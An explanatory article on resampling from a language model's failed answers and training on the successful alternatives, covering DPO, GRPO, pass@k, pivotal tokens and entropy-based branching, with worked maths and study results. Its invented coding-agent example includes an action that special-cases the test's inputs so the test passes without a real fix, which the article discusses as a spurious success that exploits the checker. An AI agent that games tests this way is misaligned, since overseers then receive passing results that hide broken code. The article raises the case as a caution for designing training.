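# Resampling after a poor first answer, and training a language model on the alternatives that succeed

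## Background: sampling answers, checking them and learning from comparisons

Resampling after a poor first answer turns a language model's own attempts into training data. A person or a program goes back to the point where an answer went wrong, has the model continue from there several more times, and checks which of the new continuations succeed. Training then makes the successful continuations more likely and the original failure less likely. The method is attractive because it requires only a way to recognise a correct answer, so nobody has to write one. In mathematics and programming, an answer key or a set of tests often makes this check easy.

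### Policies, temperature and rollouts

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program running the model draws one token, appends it, and repeats this until it draws a special token that ends the text. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with learning from rewards, such a model is a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the situation is the prompt and the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the reward typically arrives only once, when the answer is complete.

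In plain text generation, the action fully determines the next situation, which is the old text plus one token. The only randomness is in which token the model samples. Agents are models that can also run commands, edit files and read the output. Their tools can add randomness, for example when a server times out or a test depends on the clock. The natural unit of action for an agent is also larger than a token, such as "repair this function". The probability of such an action is the sum of the probabilities of all the token sequences that amount to it, so it can be sizeable even when every exact wording is rare.

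A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. If $z_v$ is the raw score that the model computes for token $v$ in situation $s$, then at temperature $\tau$ the policy $\pi$ gives that token the probability

$$\pi(v \mid s) = \frac{\exp(z_v/\tau)}{\sum_{u} \exp(z_u/\tau)}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Take two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 they become 0.94 and 0.06; at 2 they become 0.67 and 0.33. As the temperature approaches zero the most probable token wins every time, which practitioners call greedy decoding. Resampling needs a temperature above that, or every new attempt would repeat the first.

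A rollout is one sampled continuation that runs to the end of the answer or task. It can start from the prompt alone, or partway through an answer or a sequence of actions.

### Checkers and pass rates

A checker is anything that labels each rollout a success or a failure. It may be a person, a fixed rule such as an answer key or a test suite, a reward model (a second model trained on people's or machines' judgements to score answers), or a language model prompted to judge them. The pass rate at a given point is the share of rollouts from that point that the checker accepts.

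Pass@k is the chance that the checker accepts at least one of *k* rollouts. If each rollout passes independently with probability *p*, pass@k is $1 - (1-p)^k$. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), the model Codex solved one example programming problem with probability 0.17 on a single try and another with probability 0.005. By this formula, ten tries at the easier problem include a success about 84% of the time, and a hundred tries at the harder one about 39%.

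In practice nobody knows *p*, and putting an estimate of it into the formula gives answers that are too low on average. Chen and colleagues therefore draw a larger number *n* of rollouts, count the *c* that pass, and compute the chance that *k* rollouts picked at random from the *n* would include a success:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With one success in five rollouts, this estimator gives a pass@2 of 0.40, while the naive formula gives 0.36. On the paper's 164 hand-written problems, with unit tests as the checker, Codex solved 28.8% with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. The best temperature depended on the number of samples. For one of the smaller models, it was 0.2 for one sample and 0.8 for a hundred, because variety helps only when there are many samples.

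### Learning from a pair

Once some rollouts have passed and others have failed, the simplest comparison is a preference pair, two continuations of the same context with one marked chosen and the other rejected. Earlier methods first fitted a reward model to people's preferences, then used reinforcement learning to raise the reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which uses algebra to eliminate the separate reward model and trains on the pairs directly.

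The penalised problem has a known solution. The best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where *r* is the answer's reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned round, this equation expresses the reward through the policy: *r* equals $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the new and the old probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. A standard model of preferences, the Bradley–Terry model, makes the chance of preferring one answer to another depend only on the difference between their rewards. Both answers have the same prompt, so the awkward extra term cancels. What remains is a loss, a quantity for training to make small, that contains nothing but probabilities the models can compute. Its core is a margin *m*, which measures how much more strongly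 the policy favours the chosen continuation over the rejected one than the reference model does:

$$m = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

Each pair has its own margin, and the loss is an average over the pairs:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{\text{pairs in } \mathcal{D}} -\log \sigma(\beta m)$$

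The symbols are:

- $x$ is the context: the prompt, plus the shared prefix if the two continuations part only later.
- $y_w$ is the chosen continuation and $y_l$ the rejected one (the letters stand for "win" and "lose").
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of preference pairs, and $|\mathcal{D}|$ the number of pairs in it.
- $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training, with adjustable parameters $\theta$.
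- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before training.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
- $\beta$ governs how closely the policy stays to the reference model. Smaller values allow larger changes.

When training starts, the policy and the reference model agree, so every margin is zero and each pair adds $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69, to the loss. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the chosen continuation and halves that of the rejected one. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the loss on that pair falls to 0.41. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it falls only to 0.63, so training can still reduce the loss a lot by changing the policy more, and the policy ends up further from the reference model.

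Each training step pushes the probability of the chosen continuation up and that of the rejected one down, with a weight that shrinks as the gap between them widens in favor of the chosen one. Because the loss depends only on this gap, it can decrease even when both probabilities fall, as long as the rejected one falls faster.

### Learning from a group

The other common way to use the rollouts is to score them against each other as a group. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), and Yang and colleagues name it, along with its predecessor PPO, as one of the two methods that dominate current training. Both rely on the advantage of an action, which is how much the action raises the expected chance of success above what it was before. PPO trains a second model to estimate that baseline. GRPO takes it from the rollouts themselves. For each question it samples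 a group of answers, and the advantage of answer *i* is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If two of eight answers pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. In the basic version, every token of an answer gets the same advantage, regardless of where the mistake was. Training then raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers the probability of tokens with negative advantages. It also limits the size of each step and penalizes drift from a reference model.

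When all eight answers fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the comparison doesn't change the model. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives an exact formula for the update when rewards are pass-or-fail. With *c* successes among *G* answers, the update is the average direction of the successes minus that of the failures, multiplied by $\sqrt{c(G-c)}/G$. For a group of eight, the multiplier is 0.5 at an even split, 0.33 with a single success and zero when all eight pass or all eight fail.

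Using recorded solve rates for some 215,000 problems in the Big-Math collection, Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight are unanimous. A problem with a 5% pass rate yields eight straight failures about two times in three. *DAPO* (2025) discards unanimous groups, which provide no training signal, and samples further questions until the training batch is full. DPO can't learn from these questions either, because it needs both a success and a failure to form a training pair.

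### From successes alone to comparisons

Early versions of the method discarded failed attempts. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a 6-billion-parameter model write out its reasoning on each training question, kept the reasoning that led to the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on it, and repeated the loop with the improved model. This reached 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned model thirty times larger. The loop eventually stalled because questions the model failed added no training data. To fix this, they gave the model the correct answer as a hint, had it reason towards that answer, and trained on the reasoning as though there had been no hint. In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) studied a simpler method called rejection-sampling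 fine-tuning, which draws up to 100 solutions per question, drops the wrong ones, and trains on the rest. It raised LLaMA-7B's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 35.9% to 41.7%, and to 49.3% with solutions pooled from several models. The variety of the solutions mattered more than their number. A 33-billion-parameter model got 88.7 of its 100 solutions right on average, but these contained fewer than three distinct calculations per question, and training on them brought no gain. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) later examined what such filtering discards and found a substantial set of problems that a model sometimes solves and sometimes fails, which are the ones where right and wrong attempts can be compared.

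Work on preferences began using the failed answers again. In theory, DPO's pairs should come from the policy that training is aiming for, but they often came from people's rankings of other models' answers. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, approximated that policy by drawing 64 candidates from the starting model and accepting each with a probability that rises with its reward. A reward model then labeled pairs of the accepted candidates. Keeping only the best candidate is the extreme case of this procedure. Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RS-DPO*, sampled 16 responses per prompt, compared all 120 possible pairs, and kept every pair whose reward gap passed a threshold. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, replaced the reward model with an answer key. They drew 30 solutions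 to each GSM8K problem, formed ten pairs of a right and a wrong solution, and trained with DPO plus a term that directly raises the likelihood of the right solution. Each new model generated the pairs for the next round. Over four rounds, Llama-2-70B-Chat went from 55.6% to 73.1%, 78.0%, 81.1% and finally 81.6%, with most of the gain in the first round. *LegalDrill* (2026), on legal reasoning in small models, still describes this loop as a way to improve reasoning, optionally with a stronger teacher model helping to produce the pairs.

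### The four premises

The case for resampling and training on the results depends on four premises, all of which must hold. If resampling finds no better action, the computation is wasted and the model stays the same. A bad checker does more harm, because training then moves the model towards the wrong action.

1. The model gives a better action some probability. Taken literally this is almost always true, since the temperature formula gives every token a probability above zero. The practical question is how much. *DeepSeekMath* reports that reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of a majority vote over several samples but left pass@k where it was. The paper's reading is that training had promoted correct answers already within the model's reach, and had not added a more basic ability. Where the better answer was out of reach, early methods brought it in from outside: the hint in *STaR*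 does this, and Pang and colleagues added the human-written solution to the winning side on GSM8K, in case the model had found none.

2. An affordable number of samples reveals the better action. An action with probability *q* turns up on average once in every 1/*q* rollouts. The budgets in the studies above run from 16 samples per question to 100, which is cheap for a short sum. It is much less cheap for an agent that has to finish a programming task and run the tests every time. A single appearance may also not be enough to show that an action is better, if its outcome depends partly on luck.

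3. The checker tells better from worse. Zelikman and colleagues state as an assumption that reasoning which reaches the right answer is better than reasoning which does not. An answer key looks only at the end of the solution, so it also lets through spurious successes, rollouts that pass although the action behind them was wrong, lucky or an exploit of the check. Learned checkers make plainer mistakes as well: the reward model that Liu and colleagues used had an accuracy of about 73% on held-out comparisons of summaries and 70% on assistant replies.

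4. Training on the comparison makes the better action the first choice in similar situations. There is direct evidence for this in mathematics, since Pang and colleagues tested with greedy decoding on problems outside the training set, and greedy decoding shows only what the model puts first. Their results also show how much depends on the form of training. After one round, fine-tuning on the right solutions alone gave 65.2%, plain DPO on the pairs 61.8%, and DPO with the added likelihood term 73.1%. Fine-tuning on the right solutions had raised the probability of the wrong ones too, while plain DPO had lowered the probability of the right ones even as the gap widened.

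The last of these premises is the reason to include failures in the training data. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) compared families of training methods on toy problems and on full language models. Methods that draw fresh samples from the current policy, or that actively push down bad answers, generally did better than methods that only imitate good ones. Their advantage was largest when the starting model seldom gave good answers. When it already gave them often, imitation alone could do well. Resampling after a failure tends to involve good answers that the model seldom gives, because a model that usually gave them would have been less likely to need a second try.

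### A coding agent with three actions

An invented example illustrates these quantities. A coding agent is working on a program that fails one test. It has read the test and the code, and must choose one of three actions. After any of them, it keeps editing and running the program until it stops, and then the test, which serves as the checker, passes or fails. The same action can lead to a pass on one attempt and a failure on another, because the steps that follow it vary. The agent first chose action B, and the test still failed.

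| Action | What the agent does | Probability under the policy | Pass rate of rollouts that begin with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Repairs the faulty function | 0.2 | 70% |
| B | Changes a setting | 0.7 | 10% |
| C | Special-cases the test's inputs, so that the code returns the expected output for those inputs; never a real fix | 0.1 | 90% |

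## The decision point: finding where the first answer went wrong

A failed test does not show which of the coding agent's steps to return to. Restarting from the prompt repeats work that was fine, and restarting after the mistake rarely helps. The step to return to is a decision point, where the choice of what comes next substantially changes the chance of success.

### What counts as a decision point

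Let $p(s)$ be the true pass rate of rollouts from situation $s$, and $p(s,a)$ the true pass rate once the policy has taken action $a$ there. The first is an average of the second, weighted by how often the policy takes each action:

$$p(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, p(s,a)$$

For the coding agent this gives 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.30. The advantage of an action is $p(s,a) - p(s)$. Action A raises the chance of a pass from 0.30 to 0.70, and action B lowers it to 0.10. Action C never fixes anything, but it raises the chance to 0.90 because these probabilities measure only whether the checker accepts the answer.

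Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, measured such changes one token at a time. They took a solution by OpenAI's GPT-4o to a problem from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and sampled 529 new completions after each token. The chance of success was 0.31 at the start. Most tokens hardly changed it, but a few changed it by 0.2 or more, and the report calls these pivotal tokens. One was "negative", which made success likely even though GPT-4o had given it a probability of only 0.31, against 0.66 for "product". A later token, "(a)", put the solution at risk again; GPT-4o had given it a probability of 0.12, against 0.88 for "(b)". With 529 completions, the standard error of each estimate is at most about 0.02, so chance does not explain changes of 0.2 or more.

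A decision point can be a choice between valid steps. Abdin and colleagues write that pivotal tokens "often are not actual mistakes". In one of their examples, a solution can clear fractions from an equation by multiplying by each denominator in turn or by cross-multiplying. Both methods are valid, but phi-4, the 14-billion-parameter model they were training, was more reliable after cross-multiplying. A mistake can also occur at a different token from a drop in the chance of success. *Cliff Tokens* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) follows a small model, Qwen3-4B, through a problem from AIME, an American school competition. The chance of success fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and from 0.44 to 0.16 at another, but the arithmetic went wrong at neither. The chance then rose to 0.80 after the model wrote "But wait" and began to correct itself.

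An unlikely token is not necessarily a bad one either. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) made models start their answers with each of their 20 most probable first tokens. Across nine model-dataset pairs, the most probable token was between a thousand and ten million times as probable as the twentieth, but the accuracy of answers starting with each differed by at most 6.3 percentage points.

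The third thing to keep apart from a decision point is uncertainty, which researchers usually measure by entropy:

$$H(s) = -\sum_v \pi(v \mid s) \log \pi(v \mid s)$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) found that about half of the tokens in a model's reasoning have an entropy below 0.01 and only a fifth exceed 0.672. It called the high-entropy ones "forking tokens" because it views them as the points where reasoning branches. Many of them affect only the wording. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a model splitting its probability between "company" and "company's". *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identified the tokens that express the planning in a solution. Most of them had high entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens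 were planning tokens.

Low entropy is more informative than high entropy, because it limits how far the chance of success can fall. Even if every alternative to action $a$ were sure to succeed, the alternatives together carry a weight of only $1 - \pi(a \mid s)$ in the average, so

$$p(s) - p(s,a) \le 1 - \pi(a \mid s)$$

A token that the policy was 99% certain to choose can therefore lower the chance of success by at most 0.01. This makes confident mistakes hard to find. Suppose the coding agent took B 98% of the time and A the other 2%. The chance of a pass before the choice would be 0.112, and taking B would lower it by only 0.012. A search for sudden drops would miss this choice, and so would a search for uncertainty, even though A would still succeed seven times as often as B.

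Finding such cases requires forcing the model to take the alternatives and checking the results. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) does this with correct solutions. It replaces each token with the next most probable ones, lets the model continue, and marks the token as critical if every plausible substitute leads to a wrong answer. Forcing identifies different tokens than entropy does. *Cornerstones or Stumbling Blocks?* (2026) measured how much accuracy a model loses when it has to do without particular tokens, and found almost no correlation between that loss and entropy (below 0.07 on a set of 500 MATH problems).

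### Sampling from every step: the first pit

In *Self-Explore*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2024) split a wrong solution into steps and sample *k* = 4 completions from the end of each. The "first pit" is the first step from which no completion reaches the correct answer. In one GSM8K solution, it is a line that adds 0.04 instead of subtracting it. If at least one completion from every step reaches the correct answer, they discard the solution.

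The search delivers both halves of a comparison. The pit is the rejected step, and the point just before it had at least one successful completion, which can serve as the chosen continuation. (When the pit is the first step of all, they fall back on a correct solution they already have.)

The rule depends on how low the pass rate is, not how far it just fell. If an early step cuts the pass rate from 0.9 to 0.3 and a later one cuts it from 0.3 to zero, the later step is the pit, even though the earlier one caused the larger drop.

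Four samples also give only a rough estimate of the pass rate. If a step's true pass rate is 0.2, all four samples fail with probability 0.8⁴, or 41%, so the search will often mark a step as the error when the model can still recover from it. With 16 samples the figure is about 3%. For the coding agent, suppose the search has reached the point just before the choice of action, where the pass rate is 0.30. All four rollouts fail there 24% of the time, and the search then stops one step too early. If it goes on to test B, whose pass rate is 0.10, all four fail 66% of the time. The search therefore settles on B in only about half of all cases (0.76 × 0.66).

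More samples should help. Hwang and colleagues tested this by rebuilding the training data for Mistral-7B with *k* from 4 to 32 and training the model on each version. In the table below, the second and third columns are calculated by treating the samples as independent, and the rest are their measurements.

| *k* | Chance of flagging a step with a true pass rate of 0.2 | True pass rate at which a flag is as likely as not | Mean position of the first pit (MATH) | GSM8K accuracy after training | MATH accuracy after training |
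|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41% | 0.16 | 1.86 | 70.96% | 17.48% |
| 8 | 17% | 0.08 | 2.19 | 69.9% | 17.4% |
| 16 | 3% | 0.04 | 2.61 | 70.81% | 17.44% |
| 32 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 3.13 | 70.05% | 17.10% |

Drawing eight times as many samples did not improve accuracy. The differences are too small to show that it lowered accuracy, because the standard errors are about 1.3 points on GSM8K (1,319 test problems) and 0.5 points on MATH (5,000 test problems).

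The arithmetic and the experiment are compatible because *k* determines both how precisely the search measures a step's success rate and how low that rate must be for the step to be flagged. With four samples, the search tends to flag steps from which the model succeeds less than about 16% of the time. With 32, that threshold falls to about 2%, so the search finds the pit later in the solution. After action B, 32 rollouts contain at least one success 97% of the time, so the search would usually pass over B, the worst of the three actions, and look for a pit further on. The larger sample is better for judging whether a step is hopeless, but for training it is more useful to know whether the step was worse than the alternatives. Hwang and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that a step may be worth avoiding even when the model can still reach the answer from it, if other steps carry less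 risk.

False flags may also be fairly harmless here. A step with a true pass rate of 0.2 is usually a poor one, so it is still sensible to train the model to prefer a successful continuation over it. A rule that compares two pass rates benefits more from extra samples, because they make the comparison more precise without changing the standard.

### Pivotal Token Search

Abdin and colleagues use a rule of that kind. Measuring the chance of success after every token, as in the GPT-4o example, is too expensive for routine use. Their algorithm, Pivotal Token Search, finds the large changes by repeated splitting:

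1. Take a complete answer and estimate the chance of success at its start and at its end.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, drop the segment.
3. Otherwise split the segment in two, estimate the chance of success at the split, and treat each part in the same way.
4. When a segment is down to a single token, keep the token if the change across it reaches the threshold.

The saving is large when changes are rare. If a single token in a 512-token answer determines whether it succeeds, the search finds that token in nine halvings, with about ten estimates instead of several hundred.

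The second step can miss tokens that change the chance of success. If one token raises that chance by 0.4 and another in the same segment lowers it by 0.4, the chance is the same at both ends, so the search drops the segment and misses both tokens. Abdin and colleagues guarantee that the search is complete only when the chance of success moves nearly always in one direction. Their GPT-4o example doesn't meet that condition, because "negative" raises the chance and "(a)" lowers it.

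The other guarantee, that everything the search keeps is pivotal, holds only if the estimates are exact. Suppose the threshold is 0.2, the size of change that the GPT-4o example highlights, and the true chance of success stays at 0.5 throughout a stretch of text. With 16 completions per estimate, two estimates will differ by 0.2 or more about 20% of the time by chance. With 64 completions per estimate, this happens about 3% of the time.

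The method needs a reliable way to check answers, so Abdin and colleagues applied it to mathematics, question answering and code, where they could use answer keys and test suites. They kept only questions with a pass rate between 0.2 and 0.8, because pivotal tokens are rare in very easy and very hard questions. Each pivotal token yields a pair of single tokens that could follow the same prefix, one that raises the chance of success and one that lowers it. Training on these pairs helped phi-4 mainly on reasoning-heavy tests.

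### Allowing for noise

Ko and colleagues build the sampling error into the threshold. They ran 64 rollouts after each token of solutions by seven small models. With $\hat p_{t-1}$ and $\hat p_t$ as the estimated chances of success before and after token $t$, they call the token a cliff when

$$\hat p_{t-1} - \hat p_t > 0.1 + 1.645 \sqrt{\frac{\hat p_{t-1}(1-\hat p_{t-1})}{64} + \frac{\hat p_t(1-\hat p_t)}{64}}$$

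The square root is the standard error of the difference, so the threshold is higher where the estimates are less certain. The 1,610 solutions took 4,047 hours on A100 graphics processors, or about two and a half hours each.

They then tested whether these tokens matter, with new rollouts that weren't used to find them. From each failed solution with a cliff, they resampled once from just before the first cliff token and once from just after it. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM1K, a set of grade-school math problems, the pass rate was 0.60 from before the token and 0.23 from after it. With 64 samples from before the token, every failed solution in every setting yielded at least one success. With 64 samples from after it, up to a third of the solutions in some settings yielded none. Still, 32.4% of the 358 solutions that contained a cliff reached the right answer.

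Depending on the model, between 9% and 48% of the cliffs that Ko and colleagues report are tokens that the model chose with a probability above 0.99. The share grows with model size, which they take as a sign that larger models make fewer random errors and more deterministic ones. But most of these cliffs must be noise, because a token with a probability above 0.99 cannot lower the true chance of success by more than 0.01, and the smallest drop that passes their test is 0.18.

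Many of these cliffs could be noise. Where the true chance of success stays at 0.5, the test flags about one harmless token in 350, and a solution can contain hundreds of tokens, most of them near-certain. Noise would also explain why Ko and colleagues gained less from training on these cliffs than on the others. Models do make confident errors, but looking for a drop in the pass rate is the wrong way to find them.

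### Branching where the model is uncertain

Entropy takes almost no extra computation, because the model already computes the necessary probabilities as it writes. *Branching Policy Optimization* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses it to decide where an agent should try a different action. The agent first completes one full attempt. The method computes the entropy of the next token at the start of each action and picks the few steps where it is highest, at least 64 tokens apart. It restores a saved copy of the agent's environment at each of these steps, samples other actions, and runs each to the end. The advantage of an action is its own result minus the average result of the alternatives tried from the same state.

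With the model Qwen2.5-7B and roughly equal numbers of rollouts, the method beat GRPO by nearly six points on each of three tests:

- On WebShop, a simulated online shop, it scored 67.8% against 62.1%.
- On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, it scored 66.4% against 60.5%.
- On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, it scored 29.8% against 24.0%.

Part of the gain comes from choosing where to branch. On WebShop, a run of the same size without branches scored 62.4%. Branching at the steps with the lowest entropy did worse, at 60.8%, while branching at random steps gave 64.5%, at evenly spaced steps 65.2%, and at the steps with the highest entropy 67.8%. An idealised rule, which used a separately trained model to find the steps where outcomes differ most, reached 68.4%, only 0.6 points more than branching at the highest-entropy steps.

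Entropy carries information about where to branch, but it can mislead in at least three ways. First, an action can be longer than one token. He and colleagues look only at the first token, and two quite different actions can begin with the same word. If the coding agent would begin either A or B with "I will change", the first token has low entropy even though the choice between A and B is still open.

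Formatting also causes false alarms. *TreeAdv* (Cao, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) starts new branches where entropy passes a threshold, but some of these places were only spaces, brackets or LaTeX commands, where a different token seldom changes the meaning. The method therefore uses a list of tokens at which it may not branch. When it branched at the ends of sentences and paragraphs instead of using entropy, accuracy improved little in the later part of training.

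The third problem is that the tokens with the highest entropy tend to sit close together, so most of the sampling goes into one short passage. Yu, Jang and Yu (2026) found this in *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR*. For each problem of the 2026 AIME, they took one solution by a 3-billion-parameter model, chose four branching points in it, and sampled four continuations from each point. They counted how often at least one of the 17 resulting solutions was correct. Choosing the four tokens with the highest entropy gave 12.0%, less than the 13.3% from even spacing. Averaging entropy over whole sentences and branching at the start of the most uncertain ones gave 17.3%.

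Part of that improvement comes from spreading the points out. When Yu and colleagues kept the token rule but forced the points at least 5% or 10% of the solution apart, the figure rose to 14.0% and 15.3%, respectively. They credit the remainder to sentences being a better unit for finding real choices. That may be right, but the difference between 12.0% and 17.3% could be due to chance. The competition has 30 problems and they ran the experiment five times, so those figures represent 18 and 26 successes out of 150.

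Clustering is easier to establish in agents. *Agentic Entropy-Balanced Policy Optimization* (Dong, Bao and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that search the web and found that 56.5% of their high-entropy tool calls occurred consecutively. As a result, 93.4% of the branches grew from only one to three of the attempts in a batch. To reduce this clustering, the method lowers the probability of branching again after each consecutive branch.

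A sensible compromise is to shortlist positions by entropy and check them with rollouts. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* substitutes other tokens at high-entropy positions and keeps the positions where the substitution changes the outcome. This removes most false alarms with a fraction of the compute needed to test every token, but it misses any decision point that isn't on the shortlist.

### Flagging wrong steps and matching states

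A language model can also identify the first wrong step directly. Hwang and colleagues describe earlier work that labels steps using rollouts and then trains a second model to predict the labels, so that the heavy sampling happens only once. They prompted GPT-4 to find the first wrong step and write a correct continuation from there. On a matched set of 5,800 solutions, Mistral-7B reached 69.1% on GSM8K with GPT-4's data and 68.5% with data from its own rollouts. That gap is within the margin of error, and the comparison doesn't separate how well GPT-4 located the error from how well it wrote the continuation.

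A model that looks for errors will tend to overlook choices that are valid but suit the policy badly, and which choices these are depends on the policy. Hwang and colleagues also had DeepSeek-Math do the rollouts for Mistral-7B, a weaker solver. The result was 66.8%, lower than with Mistral's own rollouts. They suggest that training works better on continuations close to what the model itself would write. A stronger solver can also recover from steps after which a weaker one fails, and would then put the pit in the wrong place. One way to make the flag specific to the policy is to read it from the policy's own activations. *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes* (2026) measures the success rates of rival tokens after the same prefix and examines how well a simple linear readout can recover the differences.

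If an agent reaches the same state in two attempts, such as the same files or the same shop page with the same basket, and then takes different actions with different results, we can compare those actions without further rollouts. But one outcome per action is weak evidence, and the agent may have reached that state with different histories in the model's context, which can affect what the model does next. Plain text allows fewer such comparisons because the state is the whole text so far, and two separately written solutions share a state only up to the first token where they differ.

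Written solutions can be matched more loosely, by content. *Correct Reasoning Paths Visit Shared Decision Pivots* (Cho, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collects several correct solutions to a question and looks for the facts or steps they share. Its "decision pivots" are checkpoints that every correct solution must pass, which is a different idea from a pivotal token. A failed solution that lacks one of these checkpoints probably went wrong before reaching it. But some checkpoints may be steps that the model never misses, and resampling there would gain nothing.

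## Why sampling again can find a better action, and when it cannot

Returning to the right place helps only if the model can do better from there within an affordable number of rollouts.

### What a model usually does and what it can do

If the coding agent always took its most probable action, it would choose B every time and pass the test one time in ten. A model's probabilities come from its training, and an action that was common or useful in training can be a poor choice in a particular case.

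A fresh rollout from before the choice passes with probability 0.30. By the pass@k formula, eight of them contain at least one pass with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.30)^8 \approx 0.94$$

Some of these passes come from action C, which fixes nothing. If every pass after A or B is a real fix, the probability that a rollout ends in a real fix is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.21. The probability that at least one of eight rollouts does is 1 − 0.79⁸, or about 85%. So the agent can usually produce its own correction within eight rollouts, even though most of them fail.

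Each rollout adds less than the one before to the chance that at least one passes. The first adds 30 percentage points, the second 21, and the eighth 2.5.

In *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-4B-Base solved 6.5% of problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME on a single try and 47.0% within 128 tries. It is a separate question whether training on such rare successes adds an ability or only makes an existing one more reliable.

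### How failure selects hard cases

The sums above treat the pass rate as known, but in practice the first failure is evidence that it is low. Suppose that pass rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across a set of problems, so that the expected pass rate is 1/2 before any attempt. A problem with pass rate $p$ produces $n$ failures in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. Among the problems that have failed $n$ times, the expected pass rate is therefore

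$$E[p \mid n \text{ failures}] = \frac{\int_0^1 p(1-p)^n\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,dp} = \frac{1}{n+2}$$

If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across problems, the average chance that the next sample succeeds falls from 1/2 before any attempt to 1/3 after one failure and 1/10 after eight. Each problem's success rate stays the same, but the easier problems tend to be solved early, which leaves the harder ones. A method that resamples only after a failure therefore works on a harder set of problems than the model's average score suggests.

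Under the same assumption, the chance that $k$ further rollouts contain a success after $n$ failures is $k/(n+k+1)$. After one failure, at least one of the next eight rollouts succeeds 80% of the time. After eight failures, this falls to 47%. Putting the expected pass rate of 1/3 into the pass@k formula would give 96% for the first case, which is too high because it ignores the problems with pass rates near zero. A quarter of the problems that fail once have a pass rate above 1/2, and for those the first failure was mostly bad luck.

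The even spread is only an illustration, and real sets of problems differ a lot. If every AIME problem had a pass rate of 6.5%, 128 tries would solve practically all of them. They actually solved 47.0%, so many problems must have pass rates far below the average. Selection is much harder to see in *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (Aphale and Singh, 2026), a study of robot programming. The first program worked in 19.3% of 700 simulated scenes, and plain resampling recovered 66.7% of the failures within five retries. If every scene had a pass rate of 19.3%, five retries would be expected to recover 66%. However, the retries used a fuller instruction than the first attempt, which may have hidden some of the selection.

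### Starting over or keeping the sound part

Restarting from scratch is the simplest way to resample, but it discards whatever the failed attempt got right. Suppose a solution needs the right approach, which the model finds one time in ten, and then a calculation, which it gets right three times in ten. A restart succeeds 3% of the time, while keeping the right approach from a failed attempt and redoing only the calculation succeeds 30% of the time.

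Failed solutions often begin with correct steps worth keeping. Liu and colleagues examined 3,000 failed solutions that Qwen3-4B-Base generated during training. They used a process reward model to score each step, and counted the first step that scored below 0.8 as the first error. By this measure, 88% of the failures began with at least one correct step, and the correct opening averaged 34% of the solution. On a sample of 300, OpenAI's o1 placed the first error at the same step 60% of the time. When the two disagreed, the process reward model had usually placed the error earlier, so the true average may be higher than 34%.

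Liu and colleagues then tested whether continuing from the sound parts of failed solutions could produce correct answers, using the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME. They sampled 32 solutions to each problem, cut each failed one just before its first error, and sampled 32 continuations from each cut. For eight problems where all 32 solutions had failed, at least one continuation was correct. For one other problem, the model had found a correct solution from scratch, but no continuation of its failed attempts succeeded.

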